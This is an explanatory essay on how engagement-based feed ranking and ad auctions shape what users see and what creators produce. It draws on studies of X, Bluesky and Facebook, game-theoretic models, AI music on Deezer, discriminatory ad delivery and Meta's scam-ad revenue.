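*Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) examined the same mismatch on X by comparing the content of people's feeds with the values they said they held. According to Stanford's *How 'For You' feeds amplify outrage* (2026), 715 X users completed a survey based on a standard list of 19 values, from humility to hedonism. The researchers then scored posts from each person's "Following" and "For You" feeds on the same values. X was more likely to amplify a post into the For You feed if it conflicted with the user's values than if it matched them.

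The proposed explanation is that people reply more often to posts they object to, and X gives replies a lot of weight. 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026) reports that replies made up 6.8% of interactions and were the type of interaction that clashed with users' values. If all the other interactions were likes, X's August 2026 weights of 5 for a reply and 0.5 for a like would give replies 34 points and likes 46.6 per 100 interactions, so replies would supply about 42% of the total.

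Part of the mismatch could arise because the For You feed includes posts by strangers, which might suit people less even if the ranking ignored replies. The explanation based on replies is still plausible, because it fits how people behave and how X scores posts.

In an article for Stuff, the researchers write that the feed promoted conflicting content to both Democrats and Republicans, but more to Democrats. They also found that it favoured posts about tradition, rules and safety. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, by contrast, found that engagement-based feeds favoured individualistic values. The values that engagement-based ranking favours may therefore depend on who uses the platform, what they post and how the company weights their responses.

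X may have changed since the researchers collected their data. *Study Finds X Algorithm Prioritizes Ragebait That Disproportionately Impacts Democrats* (Bonk, 2026) reports that X's former head of product said the company had changed how it weighted replies and that ragebait had fallen. But the August settings still heavily favoured replies over likes.

The Queensland University of Technology reports that, in a 2023 experiment on X, the ranked feed increased the share of right-leaning posts by 2.9 percentage points compared with the chronological feed. The ranked feed also showed fewer posts from traditional news organisations and more from political activists. Comparing the two feeds cannot show how much of this came from pursuing engagement, because a company can also favour or demote content for other reasons.

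### Three feeds on Bluesky

Bluesky, a social network that lets outsiders build feeds, allowed a more direct test. In *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election*, Brady, Doyle and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 2,000 American users to one of three feeds for eight weeks around the 2024 presidential election.

One feed was chronological. A second, engagement-based feed started with the posts that had received the most engagement across Bluesky in the past day or week, then favoured those most similar to posts the user had engaged with before. The third, called "diversified extremity", also used predicted engagement, but it ranked political posts lower if they were toxic or came from "super-posters", and higher if they were constructive. A super-poster was anyone who posted more than five times in 24 hours, a threshold based on the most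 active 1% of accounts.

In a May 2024 pilot, the researchers made a small adjustment of this kind, multiplying the logarithm of a post's likes by about 0.965 if the post was toxic and 1.02 if it was constructive. A constructive post with about 690 likes would therefore tie with a toxic one with 1,000. Toxic posts made up 4.3% (about 11) of the 250 most-liked posts and 2.8% (7) of the top 250 after the adjustment.

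In the main experiment, the engagement-based feed amplified contentious posts compared with the chronological feed. Northwestern's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* reports increases in moral outrage and political content of roughly 37% before the election and nearly 80% after it. Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (2026) gives a post-election increase of 57.3% for political posts alone, so the nearly 80% figure probably describes moral outrage.

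People with the engagement-based feed also perceived more dislike between political groups. Their estimates of what others considered acceptable became less accurate. According to Kellogg Insight, they thought their network was less tolerant of toxic posts than it really was, which the researchers had not expected. Brady suggests that they often saw other users objecting to those posts. A quotation in Northwestern's account describes the opposite error, but Kellogg Insight's version fits better with the researchers' surprise.

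Although the engagement-based feed changed these perceptions, it had no significant effect on what participants posted, liked or shared. By contrast, *Engagement-based algorithms disrupt human social norm learning* found an effect on what people intended to post. In its four experiments, with 7,295 people using a simulated social network, engagement-based ranking made moral and emotional political posts seem more normal than they were, which was linked to a greater intention to write such posts. An intention formed in a short simulation may not last through eight weeks of ordinary use, or the effect on real posting may have been too small for the Bluesky study to detect.

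### Whose engagement counts

Hardly anyone in the Bluesky experiment engaged with toxic posts. Kellogg Insight reports that small groups post most of the extreme content and account for most of the engagement with it. An engagement-based feed can therefore reflect what other people chose, which weakens the defence that such feeds simply give people what they choose.

Suppose a network has 1,000 users, of whom 50 are extremely active. Thirty of those 50 like an insulting political post, and 20 of the other 950 users like a recipe. A feed that ranks posts by likes will put the insulting post above the recipe, although none of the 950 ordinary users liked it. Personalisation can correct this only if the system has enough information about what each ordinary user prefers.

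After the election, people with the diversified feed said they enjoyed Bluesky more than people with the engagement-based feed did. This is evidence that a feed can be less hostile without being less pleasant. Kellogg Insight also quotes Brady as saying that the new algorithm did not lose people through boredom, but the experiment was poorly suited to testing that. Participants had to log in twice a day, engage at least three times a week and keep their assigned feed as the default, which gave people who would normally have stopped using Bluesky a reason to stay.

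The diversified feed's scoring formula penalised toxic political posts directly, according to the study's supplementary material. This contradicts Kellogg Insight's description of the feed as reducing the influence of extreme users without making decisions about content. Because the penalty built some of the fall in toxicity into the feed, the experiment cannot show how much toxicity would have fallen if the researchers had only limited super-posters. Bluesky's users also lean left, so the results may not apply to a more politically mixed network.

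### Less hostility and less time

Companies have reason to worry that showing fewer hostile posts will reduce engagement. The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility* describes an experiment in which a browser extension reordered people's For You feeds on X. A language model identified hostile political posts, such as those that supported political violence or attacked opponents. The extension removed these posts for one group and promoted them for another. The first group spent slightly less time on X and gave fewer likes, while greater exposure to hostile posts went with more anger and sadness.

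People can enjoy a feed more and still spend less time on it, so the drop in time on X is compatible with the greater enjoyment reported on Bluesky. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, lowering p from 0.8 to 0.5 shortens the session from nine items to six and raises the net benefit from −1.5 to +1.5. But removing posts that people valued could also shorten their sessions, so the drop on X does not by itself show that the cleaner feed was better for them.

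## How ranking changes what creators produce

Audits like the one of Twitter compare how feeds select from existing posts. Ranking can also change which posts people write. Creators see how many views and likes each post gets, and many make more of whatever does well. If outraged posts do well, people write more of them. This affects people with chronological feeds too, because they see whatever the accounts they follow post.

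### Two creators and 1,000 views

Suppose a platform divides 1,000 views between two creators in proportion to their engagement rates. Viewers engage with calm posts 5% of the time and with outraged posts 8% of the time.

| First creator | Second creator | First creator's views | Second creator's views |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | Calm | 500 | 500 |
| Outraged | Calm | 615 | 385 |
| Calm | Outraged | 385 | 615 |
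| Outraged | Outraged | 500 | 500 |

If only one creator switches to outrage, that creator gets 8 ÷ (8 + 5) of the views, or about 615. If the other then switches too, both are back at 500. Each gains about 115 views by switching, whatever the other does, so switching is worthwhile if the added effort, harm to reputation and discomfort together matter less to them than about 115 views. If those drawbacks are equivalent to losing 50 views, both switch, and both end up worse off than if they had stayed calm. This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning neither creator can do better by changing course alone.

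The platform's figures improve in the meantime. Total engagement rises from 50 responses to 80, although neither creator has gained any views.

More competition can strengthen the incentive to switch to outrage. If ten creators share 5,000 views, each still gets 500 when all are calm. The first to switch gets about 755, a gain of 255, while one calm creator competing with nine outraged ones gets about 325.

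Losing viewers would not necessarily stop creators from switching to outrage. Suppose each creator who switches reduces the original 1,000 views by 100. The first to switch still rises from 500 views to about 554. The second would then get 346 views by staying calm or 400 by switching, so both switch and end up with 400 each.

### When showing everyone their favourite backfires

Creators can have bad incentives for reasons other than engagement. *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Recommendation Systems with Strategic Content Providers* (Ben-Porat and Tennenholtz, 2018) gives an example in which the platform knows exactly how much each item would satisfy each viewer. The first creator can make item A or item B, and the second can make only item C.

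| Item | Viewer 1 | Viewer 2 | Viewer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| C | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 |

If the platform shows each viewer the available item they would like best, A reaches viewers 2 and 3, while B would reach only viewer 3, so the first creator makes A. The viewers' total satisfaction is 2.0, but it would have been 2.6 with B. The creator has no reason to give viewer 3 a satisfaction of 0.9 when 0.2 is enough to be the item that viewer is shown.

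Ben-Porat and Tennenholtz then looked for a better rule. It had to be fair, which includes treating equally satisfying items equally and showing a viewer's favourite more often than anything else, and it had to always allow an equilibrium in which each creator settles on one item. They proved that no rule that always shows an item can meet both requirements. The proof uses three items that beat one another in a circle, as in rock, paper, scissors, so some creator can always gain by switching.

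The proposed solution sometimes shows nothing. When two items would give a viewer satisfaction of a and b, with b the larger, the rule shows the weaker item with probability a/2 and the better one with probability b − a/2. In the example, A would get 0.05 + 0.50 + 0.15 = 0.70 expected showings and B would get 0.40 + 0.35 + 0.85 = 1.60, so the creator makes B. The drawback is that viewers 1 and 3 see nothing 10% of the time and viewer 2 sees nothing 20% of the time. That may be acceptable for an optional advertisement in an app, but is harder to apply to a feed that people open to find something to read.

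### Niches or mass appeal

Whether creators specialise may depend on how much randomness there is in the recommendations. Hron, Krauth and colleagues (2022), in *Modeling Content Creator Incentives on Algorithm-Curated Platforms*, describe an "exposure game" in which each creator chooses the mix of features in one item. The system gives the item a score for each user, based on how well the mix fits that user's tastes, and shows it with probability

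e^(score / τ) ÷ sum of e^(score / τ) over all items

When τ is close to zero, the system almost always shows the item with the highest score. A larger τ spreads showings more evenly across items, as exploration does.

In a simple example, half the listeners on a music service like only jazz and the other half like only pop. Four musicians all make a blend, which scores 0.71 with everyone, so each gets 25% of the exposure. If one switches to pure jazz, which scores 1 with jazz fans and 0 with pop fans, the effect depends on τ, which sets how randomly the service chooses what to show. When τ is 0.1, that musician's share rises to about 43%. When τ is 1, it falls to about 22%, because the service still often shows jazz fans the blend and the jazz musician loses much of the pop audience.

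A lot of exploration can therefore make content blander, even though it helps a system discover neglected songs. Hron and colleagues found the same pattern when they simulated creators competing for users whose tastes came from real MovieLens and Last.fm data. With τ at 1, the creators converged on similar items. But their model treats the recommender as fixed and already trained, so it leaves out the main benefit of exploration. It also assumes that creators are equally skilled, know what users want and can control exactly how the system represents their work.

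Jagadeesan, Garg and Steinhardt (2022), in *Supply-Side Equilibria in Recommender Systems*, study the role of production costs instead. Their creators choose an item's quality as well as its genre, and the cost is quality^β. If β is 2, doubling the quality quadruples the cost. For two equally large groups of users, with a standard measure of quality, they prove that all creators can settle on a single genre only if β is no greater than

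2 ÷ (1 − similarity of the groups' tastes)

Similarity runs from 0 for groups with nothing in common to 1 for groups with identical tastes. Creators specialise above the threshold, which is 2 at a similarity of 0, 4 at 0.5 and 20 at 0.9.

For example, when the two groups' tastes have no similarity, an item that fully satisfies one group costs 1 to produce. An item that fully satisfies both costs 2 if β is 2, the same as two specialised items, but 4 if β is 4, which makes specialising cheaper. The threshold doesn't depend on the number of creators. If all creators make the same genre, competition reduces their profits to zero, whereas specialists can make a profit because they face less competition.

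*Producers Equilibria and Dynamics in Engagement-Driven Recommender Systems* (Acharya and Vangala, 2024) also finds that creators specialise, each concentrating on a single feature. These results are compatible with Hron and colleagues' finding because the models make different assumptions about costs and recommendations. Theory alone therefore cannot settle whether algorithms make culture more uniform.

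A platform's mistakes about users' tastes can also influence what creators make. *Lower Bias, Higher Welfare* (2025) models a platform that has only noisy estimates of those tastes and rewards creators for matching the estimates. If a service overestimates its listeners' taste for pop, musicians have a reason to make more pop than listeners want.

### Clickbait can accompany quality

People often talk as if creators choose between quality and clickbait. Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier (2024), in *Clickbait vs. Quality*, argue that competition for engagement encourages creators to combine them. In one version of their model:

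engagement = quality + clickbait

user's benefit = quality − clickbait / t + α

creator's cost = quality + γ × clickbait

Here, t is the user's tolerance for clickbait, α is the benefit of an item made with no effort, and γ is the cost of clickbait, which is always less than 1. Users ignore any item that would leave them worse off. A recommendation is worth 1 to the creator.

Suppose t and α are both 1 and clickbait is free. A creator who spends nothing on quality can add 1 unit of clickbait before the user's benefit falls to zero. A creator who spends 1 on quality can add 2 units, for a total engagement of 3. The higher-quality item therefore contains more clickbait, and the user gains nothing from either.

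With random recommendations, creators in this example would have no reason to invest in quality or clickbait, and users would get a benefit of 1 from the basic items. Immorlica and colleagues prove that engagement-based ranking is worse for users than random recommendations whenever α is positive and all users have the same tolerance. When tolerance varies, either can be better for users. If users vary enough, ranking by quality can produce more engagement than ranking by engagement, though a platform may have no good way to measure quality.

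Immorlica and colleagues also find that making clickbait harder to produce can reduce quality. If each unit of clickbait uses 0.5 of a creator's budget of 1, the creator can produce only 0.33 units of quality and 1.33 of clickbait, because part of the budget now goes on clickbait. They therefore suggest that platforms publish their ranking formulas, so that creators spend less effort working out how to game them. This would support X's decision to publish its weights, but the argument relies on users knowing in advance whether an item is worth their time, and real clickbait often works because they don't.

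Immorlica and colleagues tested the link between clickbait and quality using ratings of tweets by 1,730 people. They used the author's anger as a proxy for clickbait and the number of likes as a measure of quality. The correlation was 0.13 in the engagement-based feed and 0.09 in the chronological one. This is weak support for the model, because the correlations are small and because likes are themselves a form of engagement, so the result could simply mean that angry tweets get more likes.

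### Facebook's 2018 change

The best-known case of creators responding to a ranking change began in January 2018, when Facebook announced that its News Feed would favour "meaningful social interactions". According to Fox Business' *Facebook defends 2018 algorithm changes, blames 'partisan divisions' on history*, the company wanted people to interact more with friends and family.

Later that year, Jonah Peretti, the chief executive of the online publisher BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that the change rewarded divisive material. Newser's *Facebook Tweaked Its News Feed, Saw 'Unhealthy Side Effects'* reports his complaint that junk science, gross pictures and disturbing news were going viral, and that BuzzFeed's staff felt "pressure to make bad content". Peretti also said that news videos and articles about self-care and animals were struggling, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report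 in the records of the U.S. Congress (2021). The report notes that BuzzFeed had built its business on going viral, so it had an interest in opposing any change that reduced its reach.

Political parties in the European Union, Taiwan and India described a similar pressure, telling Facebook's researchers that the change had "forced them to skew negative in their communications on Facebook" (Newser). Stars and Stripes (2021) describes an internal document from April 2019 in which Facebook staff reported that European politicians thought the change had made politics worse. Polish parties spoke of a "social civil war" online.

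This is what the game with two creators would predict, and the complaints are more credible because people with different politics in several countries made similar ones. But parties also have a reason to blame Facebook for their own negative campaigning. Stronger evidence would come from counting the negative posts each party published before and after the change, and comparing those counts with the same party's counts on other platforms.

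Facebook's spokesman, Andy Stone, replied that the ranking changes were not to blame for the world's divisions, which he said had "been growing for many decades" (quoted by the News Media Alliance, a publishers' trade body). That is a reasonable answer to the claim that Facebook created political division, but it does not address the narrower complaint that the changes gave parties a reason to post more negative material.

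Engadget's *Facebook's algorithm change in 2018 benefitted Republican groups, researchers say* describes a study by Kevin Reuning and colleagues of local party pages in the United States. They concluded that the ranking changes might have doubled the total shares of local Republican posts compared with Democratic ones in the first half of 2019, even though Democratic parties posted more often. They cautioned that the cause was difficult to identify. The result concerns shares and does not show that either party changed what it wrote.

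### Learning outrage from likes

Ordinary users can change what they post in response to rewards, even if they know less about the algorithm than publishers do. Brady and colleagues (2021) analysed 12.7 million tweets by 7,331 Twitter users. People who received more likes and shares for expressing outrage were more likely to express it later. Two experiments with 240 people in total suggested that the feedback caused the change. In politically extreme networks, where outrage was already common, feedback had less effect on whether people expressed it, apparently because they followed the group's norms.

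Expressing outrage does seem to attract feedback that encourages people to express more of it. According to *The Impact of Blame Attribution on Moral Contagion in Controversial Events*, Brady and colleagues had earlier found that each word combining moral and emotional meaning was associated with an increase of about 20% in a tweet's expected retweets. If the increases compound, a tweet with three such words would be expected to get about 73% more retweets than one with none. This is a correlation, and events that prompt moral language may also be ones that people want to share.

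People would learn from likes and shares even on a platform with only chronological feeds. Ranking can strengthen this effect, because a post that gets early engagement is shown to more people who can like it. The 2021 study doesn't show how much of the learning came from Twitter's ranking and how much came from the likes and shares themselves.

### How much of the supply effect has been measured

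Clementson argues in the November 2026 commentary *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe* that research on persuasion misses a slower process. Ranking rewards some messages, people learn which ones spread, and the supply of information gradually changes for everyone. An experiment could therefore find little short-term effect on readers' opinions even if ranking had seriously damaged that supply, because the damage would reach both of the groups being compared.

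Munger, who writes the newsletter *Never Met a Science*, had already argued that social media's largest effect by far is the feedback that audiences give to producers.

Clementson is right that small effects on persuasion do not rule out large effects on supply, but they are not evidence of large effects either. Several studies show that engagement-based ranking selects angrier and more partisan posts from those available. The 2021 study gives good evidence that feedback changes how some people write. There is still no estimate of how much angrier or less accurate ranking has made the supply of posts as a whole.

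In the Bluesky experiment, the engagement-based feed had no significant effect on what participants posted, but this hardly tests Clementson's argument. The experiment changed what participants saw, while the reach of their own posts still depended on other users' feeds. To test the argument, researchers would need to change the rewards creators receive.

Hron and colleagues explain that it is difficult to test how a ranking change affects creators. A platform can give two groups of viewers different rankings, but it cannot easily do the same for two groups of creators unless each creator's work reaches only some of the viewers. Creators also take time to adapt, so a short test may end before they change what they make. They propose simulating creators' responses before a new ranking launches. This could identify risks, but the predictions would depend on assumptions about creators that researchers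 have not yet tested well. Dean and colleagues add that most models cover viewers and creators separately, so few can show how changes in one group affect the other.

### When engagement pays

Payments make these incentives stronger for professional creators. Hron and colleagues note that YouTube pays creators roughly in proportion to their views. Most earn little, but a few high earners attract most of the traffic. If 1,000 views pay $5 in the game with two creators, the extra 115 views from outrage are worth about 58 cents, which would hardly influence anyone. If the creators are competing for a million views, switching to outrage is worth about $577.

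Payments can change the form of the work as well as its tone. Jagadeesan and colleagues report that musicians have altered the length and structure of their songs in response to Spotify's algorithm and payment system.

A platform can also reward creators with exposure. In Chen, Li and Preuss's model (*Algorithmic Attention and Content Creation on Social Media Platforms*, 2026), a platform funded by advertising profits most when its ranking includes some items that viewers would be better off not seeing. The exposure encourages the creators of those items to produce more, and the extra content attracts more attention to the platform. The platform in the model has complete information, so better predictions would not remove the unwanted items.

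Generative AI makes it easier to produce content for platforms to rank. *Content Platform GenAI Regulation via Compensation* (2026) models creators who can make an item themselves or have AI make it. At equilibrium, some creators strictly prefer AI and the rest are indifferent, even when the platform pays a bonus to creators who don't strictly prefer AI. Unless the AI reproduces the original mix of content perfectly, no payment scheme of this kind can restore that mix, a result the paper calls "AI-slop".

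### AI-generated music on Deezer

*AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Wendel, 2026) reports that by October 2026 the French music streaming service Deezer was receiving nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, more than half of all uploads on peak days. These tracks accounted for only 1–3% of streams, and up to 85% of those streams were fraudulent in 2025. If the 85% figure still held, genuine listening to AI tracks would make up only about 0.15–0.45% of all streams.

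Low costs help explain why people upload so much music that hardly anyone plays. If a stream pays 0.3 cents, a song that costs $1,000 to record needs about 333,000 streams to break even, while an AI track that costs 3 cents needs ten. Someone can also collect royalties by using bots to play thousands of such tracks a few times each. When a service splits a fixed royalty pool in proportion to streams, that money comes from other musicians.

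Ranking plays a smaller part here than it does with outrage, because bots can play a track that no system recommends. Deezer also removes the AI tracks it detects from its recommendations, so the 1–3% figure does not measure how much people would listen to those tracks if Deezer recommended them like other music.

Listeners on other services may come across more AI-generated music. Wendel (2026), in *Deezer-Ipsos Survey*, reports that nearly 57% of more than 53,000 people who joined Deezer in October already had at least one fully AI-generated track in their library. In a separate survey, 74% of streaming users thought they had none in their playlists. Because one track is enough to count someone, the 57% figure is sensitive to detection errors. If Deezer's tool wrongly flagged one human-made track in 1,000, about 39% of people with 500 human-made tracks would appear to have some AI music.

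Deezer excludes the fraudulent streams it detects from royalty payments. PCWPlus' *A Deezer törölni kezdi a csalásra használt AI-zenéket* reported in July 2026 that Deezer had also begun deleting AI tracks that were linked to fraud or had gone unplayed for at least six months. These measures have to catch nearly all the fraud to make it unprofitable. If a track costs 3 cents to make and earns 30 cents from fake streams, and the bots cost nothing, uploading such tracks is profitable if more than one in ten escapes detection.

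## Advertising, pricing and the platform's own revenue

Deezer has little reason to tolerate fraudulent streams, which bring in no subscribers. A platform funded by advertising can have a reason to tolerate harmful ads, because it earns money from them. Ad systems can also harm people by not showing them an ad. For example, a platform may show a job ad mostly to men even if the employer asked it to show the ad to everyone.

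### How an ad auction works

When there is space for an ad, the platform holds an automatic auction among the advertisers trying to reach that person. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, give the formula used by Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram:

total value = advertiser's bid × estimated action rate + ad quality score

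The estimated action rate is the predicted probability that the person will do what the advertiser wants, such as click. The quality score is Meta's assessment of the ad's text and images. Meta combines these with the bid to get the ad's total value. The ad with the highest total value wins, so the highest bidder can lose. If quality scores are equal, a bid of $1.00 with a 3% chance of a click (1.00 × 0.03 = 0.030) beats a bid of $1.20 with a 2% chance (1.20 × 0.02 = 0.024). Advertisers usually set only a budget and let Meta choose the bid for each person, and Meta does not tell them what those bids were.

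Suppose an employer bids $1 per click to reach 1,000 men and 1,000 women. Everyone has a 2% chance of clicking and all quality scores are zero, so the job ad is worth $20 per 1,000 showings. Other advertisers compete harder for women. The best rival ad is equally likely to be worth any amount from $0 to $30 per 1,000 showings for a man, and from $0 to $50 for a woman. The job ad therefore wins two-thirds of the auctions for men (20 ÷ 30) and two-fifths of those for women (20 ÷ 50).

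| Case | Men reached | Women reached | Men's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original bid, equal chance of a click | 667 | 400 | 62.5% |
| Women's chance of a click rises to 2.5% | 667 | 500 | 57% |
| Original chances, bid rises to $2 | 1,000 | 800 | 56% |

The employer bid the same amount for everyone, but most of the people who saw the ad were men, even when women were more likely to click.

### Job ads that reach mostly one group

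Lambrecht and Tucker ran a field test of ads for careers in science and technology, which they intended to be gender-neutral. More men than women saw the ads on Facebook, although Facebook had more female users and women were more likely to click. They concluded that other advertisers' demand had made women more expensive to reach.

In *Discrimination through optimization* (2019), Ali, Korolova and colleagues tested that explanation by running the same ad to the same target audience with daily budgets from $1 to $50. Men made up over 55% of the people who saw it at very low budgets and under 45% at high ones. A small employer could therefore reach a lower proportion of women than a large one because it had less to spend.

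The content of an ad had a much larger effect on who saw it. With identical targeting, Ali and colleagues found that ads for lumber industry jobs reached an audience that was up to 90% male and 72% white. Ads for supermarket cashiers reached audiences up to 85% female, and ads for taxi company jobs reached audiences up to 75% Black. These are the most extreme results from a small set of ads, so they do not show how skewed the audience for a typical job ad is. Housing ads also reached different racial mixes depending on their content.

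One test suggested that much of this skew came from automated predictions. Ali and colleagues made stereotypically male and female images more than 98% transparent, so that people saw only a white square but software could still read the image. Facebook still delivered the male and female versions to significantly different audiences, even though viewers could not have been reacting to the pictures.

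A platform could reply that it was finding qualified applicants, which US law permits. To address this, Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2021), in *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads*, paired ads for jobs with similar requirements at employers with different workforces. They paired delivery jobs at Domino's, where 98% of drivers were men, with those at Instacart, where more than half were women. They also paired software engineering jobs at Nvidia and Netflix, and sales jobs at a car dealer and a jeweller. Both ads in a pair ran at the same time with the same target audience, so differences in qualifications or in who was online should have affected them equally.

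On Facebook, all nine comparisons showed a significant gender skew that matched the existing workforces. On LinkedIn, only one of nine showed a significant skew. That skew was barely significant and ran opposite to the existing workforces. Nine tests at the 95% confidence level have about a 37% chance of producing at least one significant result by luck alone. The LinkedIn evidence is also less precise, because Imana and colleagues had to infer gender from recipients' counties and could not do so for 31–43% of recipients.

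Advertisers can ask Facebook either to find people likely to act on an ad or to reach as many people as possible. Choosing reach narrowed the gap, but at least two of the three comparisons for each type of job remained significantly skewed. This makes it harder to blame the skew on employers who ask for clicks or applications. The design doesn't rule out differences in interest, which are separate from differences in qualifications. For example, women might be keener to work for Netflix than for Nvidia.

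### The 2022 settlement with Meta

The US Justice Department sued Meta over housing ads, alleging that its algorithms used characteristics such as sex and race to decide who saw them. Under a settlement of June 2022, Meta built a "variance reduction system", which compares the people who see an ad with those eligible to see it. The measure it uses is not the variance of ordinary statistics:

variance = ½ × sum over groups of |group's share of eligible audience − group's share of actual showings|

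Meta weights the eligible audience by how many ads of any kind each person has recently seen. In the employer example, if the eligible audience is half men and half women, and 62.5% of showings go to men, the variance is ½ × (12.5 + 12.5) = 12.5%. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department and Meta Platforms Inc. Reach Key Agreement*, Meta had until the end of 2023 to bring the variance for sex to 10% or less in 91.7% of housing ads, and the variance for estimated race or ethnicity to 10% or less in 81% of them. Court oversight was due to last until 27 June 2026.

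The system measures the variance while an ad runs and adjusts the bids. If too many men have seen the ad, it can raise the bid for people who would probably reduce the gap, lower the bid for others, or both. It does not receive each person's sex or race when adjusting bids, but Baumann notes that if it succeeds, the result is the same as using those characteristics directly.

Whether women benefit depends on which bids change. Raising the employer's bid for women by two-thirds would raise the number of women reached to 667, equal to the number of men. Cutting the bid for men by 40% would instead lower the number of men reached to 400, equal to the number of women. Both changes reduce the variance to zero, but only the first shows the job to more women. Philosophers call the second kind of change "levelling down", and the settlement's targets do not prevent it.

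The targets are also based on how many times ads are shown, not how many people see them. In an example from Imana and colleagues, an ad shown once each to 100 men and 100 times to one woman would count as perfectly balanced. The targets also give large campaigns no more weight than small ones. Using the sizes of political ads as a guide, they calculated that exempting the largest 19% of ads from the race target could leave out 79% of all showings. They did not find that Meta had done this.

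### Audits since the settlement

The 2025 audit by Imana and colleagues tested the system with 36 pairs of otherwise identical ads, labelling one ad in each pair as a housing ad to switch the system on. They used ads for hair products, golf, education, insurance and finance because a real housing ad without the label might have been rejected.

The system worked as the settlement intended. Racial variance exceeded 10% in all 18 relevant pairs without the system and in none with it. Imana and colleagues had to estimate the eligible audience from ads that ran with the system on, which biases the results somewhat in its favour. But the change is also clear without that estimate, as the audience for a hair-product ad went from 60–65% Black to 43–44% Black.

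Despite the improvement, ads with the system on reached 9.8% fewer people on average and cost the advertiser 12% more per person reached. In four of six tests of the hair-product ad, the ad reached fewer people in both of the groups compared, so levelling down did happen in practice.

Meta has voluntarily extended the system to employment and credit ads, but the audit found that it had much less effect on those ads. When Imana and colleagues labelled the hair-product ad as a job or credit ad, 55–60% of its audience was still Black. This comparison used only one ad, so it suggests a problem but can't show how the system affects job ads in general.

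Skewed ad delivery also occurs outside Meta. Corpus and Koenecke (2026), in *Into the Unknown*, studied a US state agency's Google Search ads for a website that helps small businesses. The agency wanted to reach men and women equally. From April to November 2024, among users whose gender Google had inferred, men received 55% of showings in a campaign set to maximise clicks and 48.6% in a parallel campaign that aimed for further use of the website. Men were more likely to click in the first campaign, so maximising clicks may have favoured them. However, the agency's baseline was the state's population, so the skew may instead reflect men searching for business terms more often.

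Corpus and Koenecke then gave separate, equal budgets to ads for men and women. Men's share in the click campaign fell to 52.2%, and part of the remaining gap probably arose because women cost more to reach. This approach excludes people whose gender Google has not inferred, so they also tried adding those people to each group. That cost less, but men's share was 54.7%, not a clear improvement on the original 55%. Employers and landlords in the United States cannot easily use separate budgets because platforms, to prevent discrimination, prohibit them from targeting by sex.

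European equality bodies have also ruled on job ads. In February 2025, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights decided that Facebook's algorithm reinforced gender stereotypes and that Meta should have monitored and adjusted it, Dotto reports for CNN. In October 2025, France's rights watchdog found indirect sex discrimination, which Meta disputed, according to Reuters' *Meta rejects French rights watchdog's ruling against algorithm* (2025). Both cases drew on tests by the campaign group Global Witness. HCAMag's *Regulator rules that Facebook's job ads algorithm is discriminatory* reports that in those tests, from 2023, ads for mechanics went mostly to men and ads for preschool teachers mostly to women. The rulings are important for the law, but because the tests are older, they add little evidence about how Facebook delivered ads in 2025.

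### Revenue from scam ads

The conflict between revenue and users' interests is most direct when the ad itself is a fraud. Horwitz (2025) reported for Reuters, based on internal documents, that Meta had projected in late 2024 that about 10% of that year's revenue, or $16 billion, would come from ads for scams and banned goods. Meta also estimated that its platforms showed users 15 billion scam ads a day. Personalisation makes this worse for some people, because the system can treat a click on one scam ad as a sign of interest and show them more like it.

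PPC Land's *Meta charged suspected fraudsters premium rates while earning billions from scam ads* reports that Meta banned advertisers only when it was at least 95% certain they were committing fraud, and charged higher prices to suspected fraudsters below that threshold. If Meta's estimates were accurate, nine in ten of the advertisers it rated 90% likely to be fraudulent were fraudulent, and it kept selling them ads.

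Charging scammers more can reduce the number of scam ads, but it does not remove the conflict between protecting users and earning revenue. Suppose a scammer pays Meta $10,000 to show an ad a million times, or $10 per 1,000 showings. If Meta raises the price to $15 and the scammer buys 800,000 showings, users see 20% fewer of the ads while Meta's revenue rises to $12,000. If the scammer buys only 600,000, revenue falls to $9,000. It is therefore hard to infer Meta's motives from the policy without data on how advertisers responded.

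Meta spokesman Andy Stone told Reuters that the documents presented a selective view and that the 10% estimate was "rough and overly-inclusive" because it counted many legitimate ads. He gave no corrected figure. Meta also said that users' reports of scam ads had fallen by 58% in 18 months. That is relevant evidence, though people do not report every scam and many do not recognise one.

The documents also described a limit on how much revenue the team that vetted suspicious advertisers could sacrifice, set at 0.15% of the company's total. Stone said this was not a hard limit. If it had been, and the 10% estimate was right, the team would have reached it after eliminating 1.5% of the revenue from scams and banned goods.

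Several legal cases now concern whether Meta is responsible for these ads. *Rhode Island sues Meta, alleging it profits from scam ads* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports the state's allegation that Meta helped create such ads as well as profiting from them. In a separate case, the Consumer Federation of America disputes Meta's claim to immunity under Section 230, the US law that protects platforms from liability for other people's content (MediaPost, *Consumer Federation Battles Meta Over Scam Ads*, 2026). Meta has also argued that its terms of service do not promise to achieve "the impossible task" of keeping all misleading content from users (MediaPost, *Meta Pushes Court To Toss Scam Ads Suit*, 2026). That argument is reasonable, but a company that fails to catch every scam can still be at fault for keeping advertisers it strongly suspects.

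### Paid placement and the platform's own products

A platform can also earn money by changing the order of ordinary results. In paid placement, a seller pays to appear higher. Abdollahpouri and colleagues note that search advertising combines the seller's bid with the likelihood of a click, much as Meta's auction does. Clear labels let users discount paid results, which would otherwise look like the platform's honest estimate of what they want.

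Self-preferencing means ranking a platform's own products above those of competitors for reasons other than their value to the user. In the leading European case, the European Commission fined Google €2.42 billion in 2017 for placing its own price-comparison service prominently in search results while demoting rival services. The Commission found that even the highest-ranked rival appeared, on average, only on the fourth page. The EU's Court of Justice upheld the decision in 2024.

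A platform's own product may rank high because it is cheaper or better, so a high position does not prove self-preferencing. A fair test would compare the product with rivals of the same price, quality and delivery time. Sales and clicks are poor controls because of exposure bias, which means that products shown more prominently tend to get more of both. If a shop lists its own batteries first for a year, they may become its best-selling batteries because of that position.

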